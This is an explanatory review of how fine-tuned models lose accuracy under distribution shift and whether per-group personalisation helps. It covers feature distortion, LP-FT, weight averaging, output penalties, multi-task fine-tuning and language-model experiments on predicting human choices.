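# How fine-tuned large models lose accuracy outside their training data, and how far they can be personalised to subpopulations

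## Fine-tuning, distribution shift and groups: the terms needed

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general image model on its own tissue slides, or a company might fine-tune a language model on letters from its customers. The fine-tuned model is usually more accurate than the original on data that resemble the fine-tuning data. Its accuracy is often much lower on data from elsewhere, such as a second hospital or next year's customers, and sometimes falls below that of the original model. One remedy is to divide the people the model serves into groups and fit a separate model to each. This makes the training data more like the data each model is used on, but leaves less data for each group. Researchers in image recognition, language processing and clinical prediction all study these problems, and they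 sometimes use the same terms to mean different things.

### Adapting a pretrained model

A developer first pretrains a large neural network, which means training it on broad data, such as web text or captioned images, with no single use in mind. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a foundation model, because many applications can start from the same network. Pretraining can improve accuracy on a specific task. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites a standard image network whose accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, rises from 94% to 98% with pretraining.

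Kumar and colleagues split such a network into a feature extractor g and a head v. The feature extractor turns an input x into a list of numbers, its features, and the head, a last linear layer, turns the features into an answer, so that f(x) = v·g(x). Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and updates both g and v. Linear probing keeps the pretrained g fixed and trains only v.

A third method, intermediate between these, is described in *LoRA* (2021). Hu, Shen and colleagues freeze the pretrained weights and add a small trainable correction to some of the network's weight matrices, so that a layer that computed W₀x now computes W₀x + BAx. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is much smaller than d and k. B starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the pretrained one. In GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights,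 a square attention matrix is 12,288 wide and has about 151 million weights, while its rank-4 correction has 98,304.

These savings make it practical to store an adapter for every group, or even for every user. With rank 4 and corrections to two kinds of attention matrix, one LoRA adapter for GPT-3 takes up 35 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned copy. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted models then need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. However, an operator who merges the correction into W₀ to save time cannot easily process inputs for different adapters in one batch.

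### What can change between two hospitals

Suppose hospital A fine-tunes a model to recognise tumours in tissue images, and hospital B uses it. New images from A are in-distribution (ID) data, because they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Images from B are out-of-distribution (OOD). Both terms are defined relative to the fine-tuning data only, so B's images are OOD even if the pretraining data contained thousands like them.

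The benchmark *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes a real case close to this one. It collects ten datasets in which the data change between training and use, one of them made up of small image patches from slides of breast cancer metastases. A model trained in the ordinary way on patches from three hospitals reached 93.2% accuracy on ID patches and 70.3% on patches from a hospital not in its training data. The 302,436 training patches came from only 30 slides, and according to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which uses the same data, the ID test patches came from those slides too. The 93.2% may therefore overstate the model's accuracy even for new patients at the three training hospitals.

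Several different changes could cause such a fall. Under covariate shift, how often each input occurs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, Hospital B might stain its slides a deeper pink or use another scanner, but the correct diagnosis for the same tissue would not change, so a single model could in principle be right at both hospitals.

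Under concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. B's pathologists might count an early lesion as tumour where A's do not, so the same image would have a different correct label in each place. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case for a yes-or-no task, in which the probabilities of the two answers are swapped and the old and new tasks directly conflict. No model can then be accurate in both places unless its input indicates where it is being used. Koh and colleagues regard concept shift as common in medicine, where clinical procedures and the definitions of diagnoses change over time.

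Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of the groups in the data but not the distribution within each group. If group g has data distribution P_g, hospital A's data follow the weighted sum Σ α_g P_g and hospital B's follow Σ β_g P_g, where the weights α_g and β_g are the group's share of the data at each hospital. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older patients. If 80% of A's patients are under 65 but only 30% of B's are, the model's overall accuracy is 92% at A and 84.5% at B. It is 7.5 points lower at B even though accuracy within each group is the same at both hospitals.

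Papers disagree on what this last term covers. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also applies it to groups that are absent from training, whereas Koh and colleagues classify unseen hospitals and users separately, as domain generalisation. The narrower sense, the same groups in new proportions, is more useful here because a developer can only reweight groups that are in the data. *Change is Hard* also explains why so many studies report accuracy for the worst-served group. The average loss under any mix is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst possible mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. A developer who does not know the future mix can guard against every possibility by reducing that group's loss.

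In practice the categories overlap. The survey by Yang and colleagues also lists label shift, in which some answers become more or less common but the inputs that go with each answer look the same, as when a referral centre sees more tumours. A change in the mix of groups can also look like concept shift if the model's inputs don't include group membership. Suppose the same image means something different in older patients, and the model does not receive the patient's age. The best answer for that image then depends on the proportion of older patients at the hospital. Adding age as an input would make the shift a simple change in proportions again.

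### Four quantities that share the name "degradation"

When a paper reports that fine-tuning "degrades" a model out of distribution, it may mean any of four things. The simplest is low OOD accuracy: the model is often wrong at hospital B. The second is the ID–OOD gap, which is the model's accuracy at A minus accuracy at B. The third is the change from the pretrained model, which compares accuracy at B before and after fine-tuning on A's data. The fourth is the shortfall against a model trained on the target data, which is how much less accurate A's model is at B than a model trained on B's own patients.

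The invented figures below, all percentages or percentage points, describe three models that hospital A has fine-tuned for different tasks.

| Task | Pretrained model, at B | Fine-tuned on A, at A | Fine-tuned on A, at B (OOD accuracy) | Trained on B, at B | ID–OOD gap | Change from pretrained | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in tissue | 50 | 95 | 78 | 94 | 17 | +28 | 16 |
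| Fracture on X-ray | 82 | 81 | 78 | 88 | 3 | −4 | 10 |
| Readmission from notes | 55 | 75 | 62 | 63 | 13 | +7 | 1 |

The tumour and fracture models are equally accurate at B, but fine-tuning helped only the tumour model, which improved by 28 points despite its wide gap. The fracture model has the smallest gap of the three, yet the pretrained model would have been more accurate at B without fine-tuning. The readmission model has a wide gap and is only 62% accurate, but training on B's own data would add just one point because readmission is hard to predict for those patients.

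Published results show the same disagreements. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, fine-tuned CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures. On DomainNet, where a model is trained on one style of image, such as sketches, and tested on others, full fine-tuning lowered OOD accuracy from 70.1% to 61.5%. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras, the same procedure raised the OOD score at new camera sites from 12.7 to 36.4. This score is macro-F1, which balances missed animals against false identifications and gives each species equal weight. The iWildCam model still had an ID–OOD gap of about ten points, so judging by the gap alone would mean counting a near tripling of the OOD score as degradation.

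The measured effect of fine-tuning also depends on the choice of OOD data. After full fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, CLIP's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 73.9% on ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection of similar pictures. It fell from 51.6% to 40.0% on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures that image models tend to get wrong. Accuracy averaged over four such test sets fell by 2.6 points, which doesn't show how much the results differed between sets.

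Measuring the change from the pretrained model requires a pretrained model that can already do the task. CLIP can, because it matches a picture against the names of the possible answers. Many image models cannot do the task until someone trains a head for them, and Aminbeidokhti and colleagues leave the "before" entry blank for two such models. Studies of these models often compare fine-tuning with linear probing instead, as Kumar and colleagues do in their paper on how fine-tuning distorts pretrained features. That comparison is informative, but both models in it have been adapted, so it doesn't measure the change from the pretrained model.

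The shortfall is the hardest of the four to obtain and, for a hospital deciding whether to collect its own data, the one to ask for. Koh and colleagues argue that the ordinary ID–OOD gap mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the test. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, for example, and a detector of wheat heads will do worse there whatever its training. Their preferred remedy is to hold the test data fixed and vary the training data. Since few datasets contain enough target examples for a full training run, they often replace part of the original training set with target data and keep its size the same. On RxRx1, a task with microscope images of cells from different experimental batches, accuracy was 35.9% on ID data and 29.9% on new batches, a gap of 6 points. With some data from the new batches in training it was 39.8%, a shortfall of nearly 10. (Koh and colleagues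 print that 39.8% in their in-distribution column, so their "gap" for this dataset is what is here the shortfall.)

The reverse case appeared in records of police stops in New York. Models predicted whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one, and their accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between places. Koh and colleagues trained models specifically on the groups with the worst results, but the disparities did not shrink, so personalisation does not help in this case. They attributed the disparities to noisier data for some groups, possibly caused by biased policing.

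Image models with higher ID accuracy tend to have higher OOD accuracy as well, so *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines effective robustness as OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts. It also defines relative robustness, the effect of an intervention on accuracy under shift, which is close to the third measure above. Effective robustness depends on which test set counts as ID, which makes it hard to compare models trained on different data. When Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) controlled for several ID test sets at once in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models shrank considerably.

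### Groups and individuals

A group is any part of the population that shares an attribute, a behaviour, a place or a period. A shared model learns from the data of all groups together. A personalised model's output depends on whom it serves. Developers can build one by adding the group as an input, or by training an adapter or a separate model for each group.

Personalising to a group and personalising to an individual use different data. Hospital B can use the over-65 model for a 70-year-old woman on her first visit, even though the model has learned nothing from her, provided that the hospital knows her age and she resembles other patients over 65 in the ways that affect the model's accuracy. A model fitted to her alone could pick up what is unusual about her, but it would need earlier scans of her, and on a first visit there are none.

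Accuracy can differ widely between individuals. In a WILDS task with Amazon reviews, the model predicts star ratings from the text of reviews by people who are absent from the training data. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but at the tenth percentile of reviewers it was 53.8%. Some of that gap must be due to chance, because each reviewer supplies a limited number of reviews. A personal model might close the rest if it had data from the reviewer to learn from.

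A model fitted to a narrower group can match the group's members better, but there are fewer examples to fit it with.

Whether a separate model for each group beats a shared one depends on how much the groups differ and how much data each has. Dividing hospital data into groups can leave some with few examples. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, has 167,093 training images. When they divided it by patient attribute and by whether the X-ray showed any disease, the largest group had 51,606 images and the smallest 506. Koh and colleagues sorted molecules by chemical structure into 44,930 training groups, which averaged only 7.8 molecules each. On these data, three methods that use group labels in training did worse than ordinary training that ignored the labels, which Koh and colleagues attributed partly to the small groups.

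The allocation of a group is the fraction of a fixed training budget that comes from that group, so giving more to one group means giving less to another. The benefit of personalisation is the smallest accuracy gain that any group gets from using the personalised model instead of the generic one. If three groups gain 6 points, gain 3 points and lose 1 point, the benefit is −1 point, even if the average gain is positive.

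## How fine-tuning distorts what a model already knew

A hospital that wants separate models for its younger and older patients will usually fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained network, each on a narrow set of data. Each copy can then lose accuracy on inputs unlike the data it was fine-tuned on. The best-known explanation, from Kumar and colleagues, is that the feature extractor and the head change together during fine-tuning. If they are right, linear probing, which trains only the head and leaves the features unchanged, should sometimes be more accurate out of distribution than full fine-tuning.

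### Why the head stops fitting the features

The explanation starts with a linear model whose output for an input x is v·Bx, where the matrix B is the feature extractor and the vector v is the head. Kumar and colleagues assume that some pair v* and B* gives the correct output for every input, ID or OOD, and that pretraining has produced a matrix close to B*. The fine-tuning data span only part of the input space, for example 5,000 of 10,000 dimensions, while OOD inputs also vary along the other dimensions.

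For each training example x with correct answer y, gradient descent changes B in proportion to v(y − v·Bx)xᵀ. If a direction u is at right angles to every training example, then xᵀu = 0 for all of them, and no update changes Bu. In the directions that the training data cover, the features keep changing until the errors are gone. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. The head learns only from the changed features, so it comes to fit those and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

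An example with two inputs shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and the model computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has found ideal features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so a head of v = 1 would be right for every input. The developer, not knowing this, starts the head at v = 0.2 and fine-tunes on data in which x₂ is always 0.

The weight b₂ stays at 1 because it is multiplied by x₂, which is 0 in the training data, so it has no effect on the training error. The other two weights grow until vb₁ = 1. If e is the model's error on an example, v changes at a rate proportional to b₁x₁e and b₁ at a rate proportional to vx₁e. This means v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, so v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of 0.04 − 1 = −0.96. This is exact for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Substituting b₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + 0.96v² − 1 = 0, so training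 ends at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.26.

The fine-tuned model fits x₁ perfectly because the product of the two weights is 1, but for x₂ it computes 0.79x₂, about 21% too low. Linear probing holds b₁ at 1, so v has to rise to 1 to fit the training data, which makes the model correct on x₂ as well. Stopping fine-tuning early would increase the error on x₂, because v is below 0.79 at every earlier point.

The fine-tuned model does worse on x₂ than the linear-probed model, but no worse than it did at the start, when it computed 0.2x₂. Kumar and colleagues also compare fine-tuning with linear probing in their proofs and experiments.

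In the general linear model, the OOD error of fine-tuning has a proven lower bound that holds at every moment of training. The bound rises with the distance between the initial head v₀ and the ideal head v*, measured as φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|. The proof has two cases. If the head stays far from v*, the model is wrong in the directions that the training data do not cover, where the features have not changed. If the head gets close to v*, the features in the covered directions must also have changed a lot, because the head and these features change together, and the model is wrong there. The theorem guarantees errors in some of the uncovered directions, but not necessarily in all of them.

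In the two-input example, starting the head v at 0.8 instead of 0.2 reduces the final error on x₂ from 21% to about 9%. Starting it at 1 removes the error, because the model already fits the training data and fine-tuning changes nothing. This suggests using linear probing to find a good head first, then fine-tuning all the weights. Practitioners had used this two-step procedure, called LP-FT, before, but Kumar and colleagues were the first to propose it as a way to protect OOD accuracy.

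### The comparison on ten datasets

Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, linear probing and LP-FT (linear probing followed by full fine-tuning) on deep image networks, using six training tasks and ten out-of-distribution test sets. In one task, the "bear" class contained black bears and sloth bears in training, and brown bears and polar bears in the out-of-distribution test set. The researchers chose the learning rates using only in-distribution data. The figures below are accuracies in per cent.

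| Training data | Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | STL, a different photograph collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10.1, collected in nearly the same way | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30, 30 broad categories | Other subtypes in each category | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17, 17 kinds of animal | Other subtypes of each kind | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
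| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art, paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet | Four ImageNet variants, averaged | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| | **Average of the ten OOD sets** | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| | **Average of the six ID sets** | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

On average, full fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate than linear probing in distribution and 7 points less accurate out of distribution (OOD). Without the sketches, the OOD gap would be 5 points. Full fine-tuning did worse than linear probing even on the sketches themselves (84.5% against 89.4%), possibly because the training set had only about 20,000 images. The ten OOD results are also not independent. For instance, all four ImageNet variants test the same fine-tuned model from a single training run. Still, linear probing was more accurate on eight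 of the ten OOD sets, and the two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, are the sets whose creators tried to reproduce the original data.

LP-FT had the highest average accuracy on both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution data, and needed about as much computation as full fine-tuning. On the satellite images, however, its ID accuracy was lower, at 51.8% against 56.5% for full fine-tuning.

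These accuracies fit the explanation, but they could also have other causes, such as choosing the learning rate and stopping point on ID data. When Kumar and colleagues chose both using the OOD test data, full fine-tuning rose to 61.3% and linear probing to 67.1%, so most of the gap remained. They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of Living-17 images, and found an average distance of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The linear model correctly predicts that the ID features move farther. But it also predicts no movement at all in directions outside the training data, and the OOD features moved almost 90% as far as the ID ones. The result for LP-FT is more convincing, since it moved both sets of features by only about 0.001.

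### When a better starting head is not enough

If the pretrained features are perfect, linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) provably does not change them. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a harder case, in which the task needs a feature the pretrained model lacks. In the paper's setup, the correct answer is a sum of m + 1 features, and pretraining has found m of them. Linear probing cannot use the missing feature, so it changes the head's weights on the other m to compensate. As fine-tuning then learns the missing feature, those weights have to change back, and the old features shift in the process.

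A simulation of this used 20 pretrained features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples. LP-FT did well at first but eventually distorted the pretrained features about as much as full fine-tuning did. Two other methods kept the distortion low. One used a much higher learning rate for the head than for the features, and the other penalised the distance of the feature weights from their pretrained values. Both learned the new feature but took many more passes through the data.

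The simulation used test data from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not measure OOD accuracy. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues found LP-FT better than both of these alternatives. The two findings are compatible if CLIP-like networks already contain most of the features needed to recognise animals. A task further from the pretraining data, such as reading an unusual kind of scan, may be closer to the simulation.

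Small training sets are another difficulty. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a 2022 workshop abstract, recommends LP-FT alongside tuning only selected parts of a model. But *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found LP-FT generally ineffective for vision transformers, which are now common in image recognition. It argues that there is usually too little target data to update a whole network, whatever the starting head. Kumar and colleagues had at least 20,000 training images for every task, far more than most groups of patients or users would supply. Even so, *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) reports less distortion with LP-FT in models tuned for a single client.

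### Averaging weights

WiSE-FT leaves the fine-tuning as it is and corrects the result afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues proposed it in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2021). The developer averages the pretrained and fine-tuned models weight by weight:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ_pretrained + αθ_fine-tuned

Setting α = 0 gives the pretrained model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The average is a single network of the same size, so it runs no slower. Trying several values of α requires no further training. However, the pretrained model must already be able to do the task, as CLIP can.

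A variant of the two-input example shows the drawback of averaging. Suppose the pretrained model has v = 1, b₂ = 1 and b₁ = 0.5, so it is right on x₂ but gives half the correct value on x₁. Fine-tuning on x₁ alone ends at v ≈ 1.20 and b₁ ≈ 0.83. The model now fits x₁ but is 20% too high on x₂, where it was right before. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights with α = 0.5 halves the error on x₂ to 10%, but leaves the model 27% too low on x₁. Deep networks can do better than this. Kumar and colleagues cite WiSE-FT as having eased the trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, and suggest that it could help on their own datasets too.

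A developer can also average several fine-tuned models. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues use a known formula for the expected OOD error of an average of M models, which is approximately

bias² + (1/M)·variance + ((M − 1)/M)·covariance,

plus a term that grows as the models' weights move further apart. The variance is how much a single model's predictions vary between training runs, and the covariance is how far the models vary together. With ten models the variance counts for a tenth and the covariance for nine tenths, so averaging helps little if all ten make the same errors.

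Training ten large models takes a lot of compute, so implicit ensembling aims for the same effect in one run. One such method, Mixout, replaces a random fraction p of the weights with their pretrained values at each training step. Every step therefore trains a slightly different network, and the final model behaves like an average of them. A larger p makes these networks less alike, which reduces the covariance, but it also holds the model closer to its pretrained state, so it learns less of the new task. This lowers in-distribution (ID) accuracy, especially where the pretrained model is poor to begin with.

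Aminbeidokhti and colleagues therefore developed GMixout, a version of Mixout that keeps each random selection for many steps and replaces the fixed pretrained values with a running average of the weights so far. They report that it outperformed Mixout, averages of separately trained models and LoRA-type methods on five image benchmarks. When they trained CLIP on DomainNet sketches, a plain running average of the weights raised ID accuracy but was much less accurate than LoRA on the other image styles. None of the existing methods in that comparison was more accurate on those styles than the pretrained model without fine-tuning.

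### Penalising changes in the output

The methods above restrict a model's weights, although users see only its outputs. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises changes in the outputs, by including in the training loss the average squared difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and pretrained models.

The effect of this penalty depends on the inputs used to compute it. In the last version of the two-input example, a penalty computed on the training data would protect nothing, because x₂ is always 0 there. If the developer could compute it on inputs that vary only in x₂, it would pull the product vb₂ back to 1 whenever v changed. Training would then end with vb₁ and vb₂ both equal to 1, and the model would be right on both inputs. Real OOD data are seldom available in advance, so Yuan and colleagues simulate them by randomly altering the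 training pictures. A second penalty discourages the fine-tuned model from giving different answers for a picture and its altered copy.

They fine-tuned several CLIP models on ImageNet and tested them on variants of it. These are their results for a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and an older type of network (ResNet-50), in per cent:

| Method | ViT-B/16, ID | ViT-B/16, OOD | ResNet-50, ID | ResNet-50, OOD |
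|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 68.3 | 59.4 | 59.8 | 43.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 54.1 | 76.2 | 41.6 |
| Penalty on change in weights | 75.5 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 42.4 |
| Penalty on change in features | 81.4 | 60.5 | 76.4 | 41.7 |
| Both output penalties | 83.3 | 63.0 | 76.9 | 46.3 |

Holding the weights near their old values reduced in-distribution (ID) accuracy by 6 points on one network and 12 on the other, and on ResNet-50 it left out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy below that of the pretrained model. The output penalties did not reduce ID accuracy, and only they raised ResNet-50's OOD accuracy above its pretrained level. These are a research team's results for its own method, reported without error ranges, so the exact margins deserve some caution.

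Staying close to the pretrained model also explains only part of the gain. On a third network, ViT-B/32, Yuan and colleagues tried the second penalty alone, which does not involve the pretrained model. It raised ID accuracy from 76.2% to 78.6% and OOD accuracy from 45.4% to 48.5%. Adding the first penalty brought OOD accuracy to 52.2%, above the pretrained model's 49.8%. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on altered pictures. Such training may help less when nobody knows what alterations to expect, for example when the change is in how people write.

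### Training on the old task as well

A more direct way to keep what pretraining taught a model is to continue the pretraining task during fine-tuning. Chemists have tested this on atomistic models, networks that take the positions of atoms in a molecule or crystal as input. Pretraining teaches them to predict energies and the forces on each atom, and fine-tuning then adapts them to another property. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, 2026) fine-tuned models to predict eight molecular properties using QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small organic molecules. For each property, they set aside the 10% of molecules with the rarest values as OOD data. They compared each fine-tuned model with the same network trained from scratch.

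Fine-tuning JMP-L improved on training from scratch by an average of 16.9% in distribution and 9.7% out of distribution. But out of distribution it did worse than training from scratch on two properties, by 3.6% for polarisability and 13.6% for the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread over the molecule. The study's main model, DPA-3.1-3M, gained 17.8% in distribution and only 5.6% out of distribution. It also did worse than training from scratch on two properties, including the dipole moment. The JMP-L run used smaller learning rates, especially in the early layers, to limit the change in its features, and Zhang and colleagues think this explains its larger out-of-distribution gain.

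Linear probing did slightly better than fine-tuning out of distribution, improving on training from scratch by 7.8%, but its in-distribution accuracy was 37% worse, a much larger loss than the 2 points in the image experiments. Energies and forces are a different kind of quantity from most of the eight properties, so training only a head on unchanged features was not enough.

In multi-task fine-tuning, the network has two heads on a shared set of features. One head learns the new property while the other continues to predict energies and forces, and the loss is a weighted sum of the two. With this method, DPA-3.1-3M gained 17.3% over training from scratch on ID molecules and 17.1% on OOD ones, so the extra OOD accuracy came with almost no loss of ID accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the generalisation gap has closed is true only of these gains, because the errors themselves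 are still much larger on OOD molecules. For the energy gap between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron levels, the typical error was 0.0034 hartree (a unit of energy) on ID molecules and 0.0171 on OOD ones, five times as much. On the dipole moment, multi-task fine-tuning only equalled training from scratch, and linear probing was the best of the four methods.

Two further findings do not fit the explanation by Kumar and colleagues well. The first is that fine-tuning can move OOD features more than ID features. Zhang and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning shifted the distribution of features in DPA-3.1-3M, and found a distance of 3.75 for ID molecules and 6.54 for OOD molecules. In Kumar and colleagues' linear model, and in the Living-17 images, the ID features moved more. The two teams used different measures, and the OOD molecules are unusual in their property values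 but not necessarily in their structures. Still, fine-tuning can evidently damage OOD features by moving them too much as well as by moving them too little. Multi-task fine-tuning reduced the distances to 1.49 for ID molecules and 1.97 for OOD molecules.

A network trained from random weights on both tasks together had lower OOD error than the ordinary fine-tuned model on three properties. It had no pretrained knowledge to preserve, so some of the benefit of joint training must come from the additional data. Those data also have to suit the task. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the organic molecules in the second task with inorganic crystals, catalysts or metal-organic frameworks, OOD error rose by 18% to 22%, and in two of the three cases it was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

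*Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods, including freezing some layers, LoRA, and replay, which mixes examples like those from pretraining into the fine-tuning data. The models predicted energies and forces both before and after fine-tuning. Only replay consistently kept them reliable on other materials. It worked even without the original labels, using the pretrained model's own predictions instead. That version closely resembles penalising changes in the model's output on a broad set of real inputs rather than on altered copies.

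Tompa and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning was the best choice for a model that would handle only one chemical system. They also found that the quality of the pretrained model and careful training settings often mattered more than which of the seven methods was used. Developers of language models also use replay to reduce forgetting, but they face some complications of their own.

### Weak features and small shifts

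The case for protecting pretrained features depends on their quality. Kumar and colleagues tested this by repeating the Living-17 experiment with an older pretrained network that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning now beat linear probing both ID (96% to 92%) and OOD (71% to 66%).

The same thing happens in the two-input example. Let the head start at v = 0.2 as before, but give the model a weak first feature, b₁ = 0.5. Linear probing has to raise the head to v = 2 to fit the training data, which doubles the model's answer on x₂ from its correct value. LP-FT then stays there because it has no training error left to correct. Full fine-tuning ends at v ≈ 0.95 and is only 5% too low on x₂, because it corrects the weak feature, so the head doesn't have to compensate for it.

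The wildlife photographs of iWildCam are a realistic case where pretrained features are weak. As the previous section reported, fine-tuning nearly tripled CLIP's OOD score on them. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 11% to 70% on ID data and from 15% to 64% at new camera sites. A developer would gain little here by protecting the pretrained features too firmly. For a hospital, the first thing to check is therefore how well the pretrained model does on the hospital's task before any fine-tuning.

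Full fine-tuning also does better when the new data differ only slightly from the training data. It beat linear probing by almost 10 points on CIFAR-10.1 and by about 2 on ImageNet-V2. In the original two-input example, the fine-tuned model underestimates x₂'s contribution by 21%, but if x₂ is only a tenth as large as x₁, the total is less than 2% too low. A better fit to what the old and new data have in common can easily outweigh an error that small.

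### Whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy

*Accuracy on the Line* reported that ID and OOD accuracy rise together across a wide range of image models, whereas they should often move in opposite directions if full fine-tuning raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. The OOD accuracy of many models, plotted against their ID accuracy, lay close to a straight line for everyday photographs, satellite images and the iWildCam photographs. The relation was weaker for the slides of breast cancer metastases. Where the relation is strong, a developer can choose the model with the highest ID accuracy.

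Teney and colleagues disputed this as a general rule in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), where they found real datasets on which the models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. They also argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of the models they selected. A study that compares only models from ordinary training, with settings chosen for ID accuracy, leaves out the models that give up some ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy.

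Whether ID and OOD accuracy rise together in fine-tuning depends on how good the pretrained model already is. On iWildCam, where CLIP starts out weak, the methods that Yuan and colleagues compared on ViT-B/16 rank similarly on ID and OOD data. The pretrained model has the lowest accuracy on both, ordinary fine-tuning the second lowest and their own method the highest. On ImageNet, where CLIP starts out strong, the rankings for the same network don't match in this way. Ordinary fine-tuning and two of the rival methods have ID accuracies of 81.3% to 81.4%, but their OOD accuracies are 54.1%, 54.6% and 60.5%. A developer who compared these three on held-out ID data would have no reason to choose the third, even though it is about 6 points more accurate on OOD data.

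## What language models lose when they are fine-tuned

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model to sort its customers' letters into complaints, orders and questions. The model may sort badly when letters arrive from a new kind of customer, which is a failure at the task it was meant to learn. It may also get worse at unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic or writing code. Researchers call this second problem forgetting, and they measure it by testing the model on such tasks before and after fine-tuning. A model can get worse at writing code and still correctly sort letters from new kinds of customers, so researchers need to measure the two problems separately.

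Early work mostly tested models on new data for the task they were fine-tuned on. Two benchmarks, GLUE-X (2022) and BOSS (2023), test fine-tuned models on ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, using text from sources other than the training data. Most of these tasks have a short, fixed list of answers. More recent studies cover messier problems, including predicting what a person will choose next.

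### New participants and new experiments

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen language models to predict what people do in psychology experiments. The models had between 135 million and 14 billion weights, and all were fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. The training data, Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, written out as text. Each prompt holds one participant's whole session, and the model predicts each choice from the instructions, what the participant has seen and the choices so far. Oh and Gobet tested the models on new participants in the same experiments (ID data) and on eighteen experiments absent from training (OOD data).

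The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 61%.

On new participants, all fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B, which scored 0.647. On new experiments, where Qwen3-14B scored 0.869, only three beat it. Those three certainly gained from fine-tuning, because no untuned model did better than 0.869. But fine-tuning didn't necessarily harm the other eleven, since most of them are far smaller than Qwen3-14B, and some accept such short inputs that they missed between 25% and 40% of the trials.

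Eight of the models accept inputs of the same length, so they are easier to compare. On new participants, they scored from 0.509 to 0.537, which corresponds to a typical probability of 60% down to 58%. On new experiments, they scored from 0.788 to 1.033, or 45% down to 36%. The next table shows how much the score improved with a model ten times larger.

| Model family | New participants, before fine-tuning | New participants, after | New experiments, before fine-tuning | New experiments, after |
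|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama-3 | 0.177 | 0.026 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the advantage that larger models had on new participants, but very little of their advantage on new experiments. A developer who tested only on new participants would therefore have good reason to choose the smallest model. The Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights and a rank-64 adapter scored 0.513, slightly better than the 0.516 of the 14-billion-weight model with a rank-4 adapter (lower is better).

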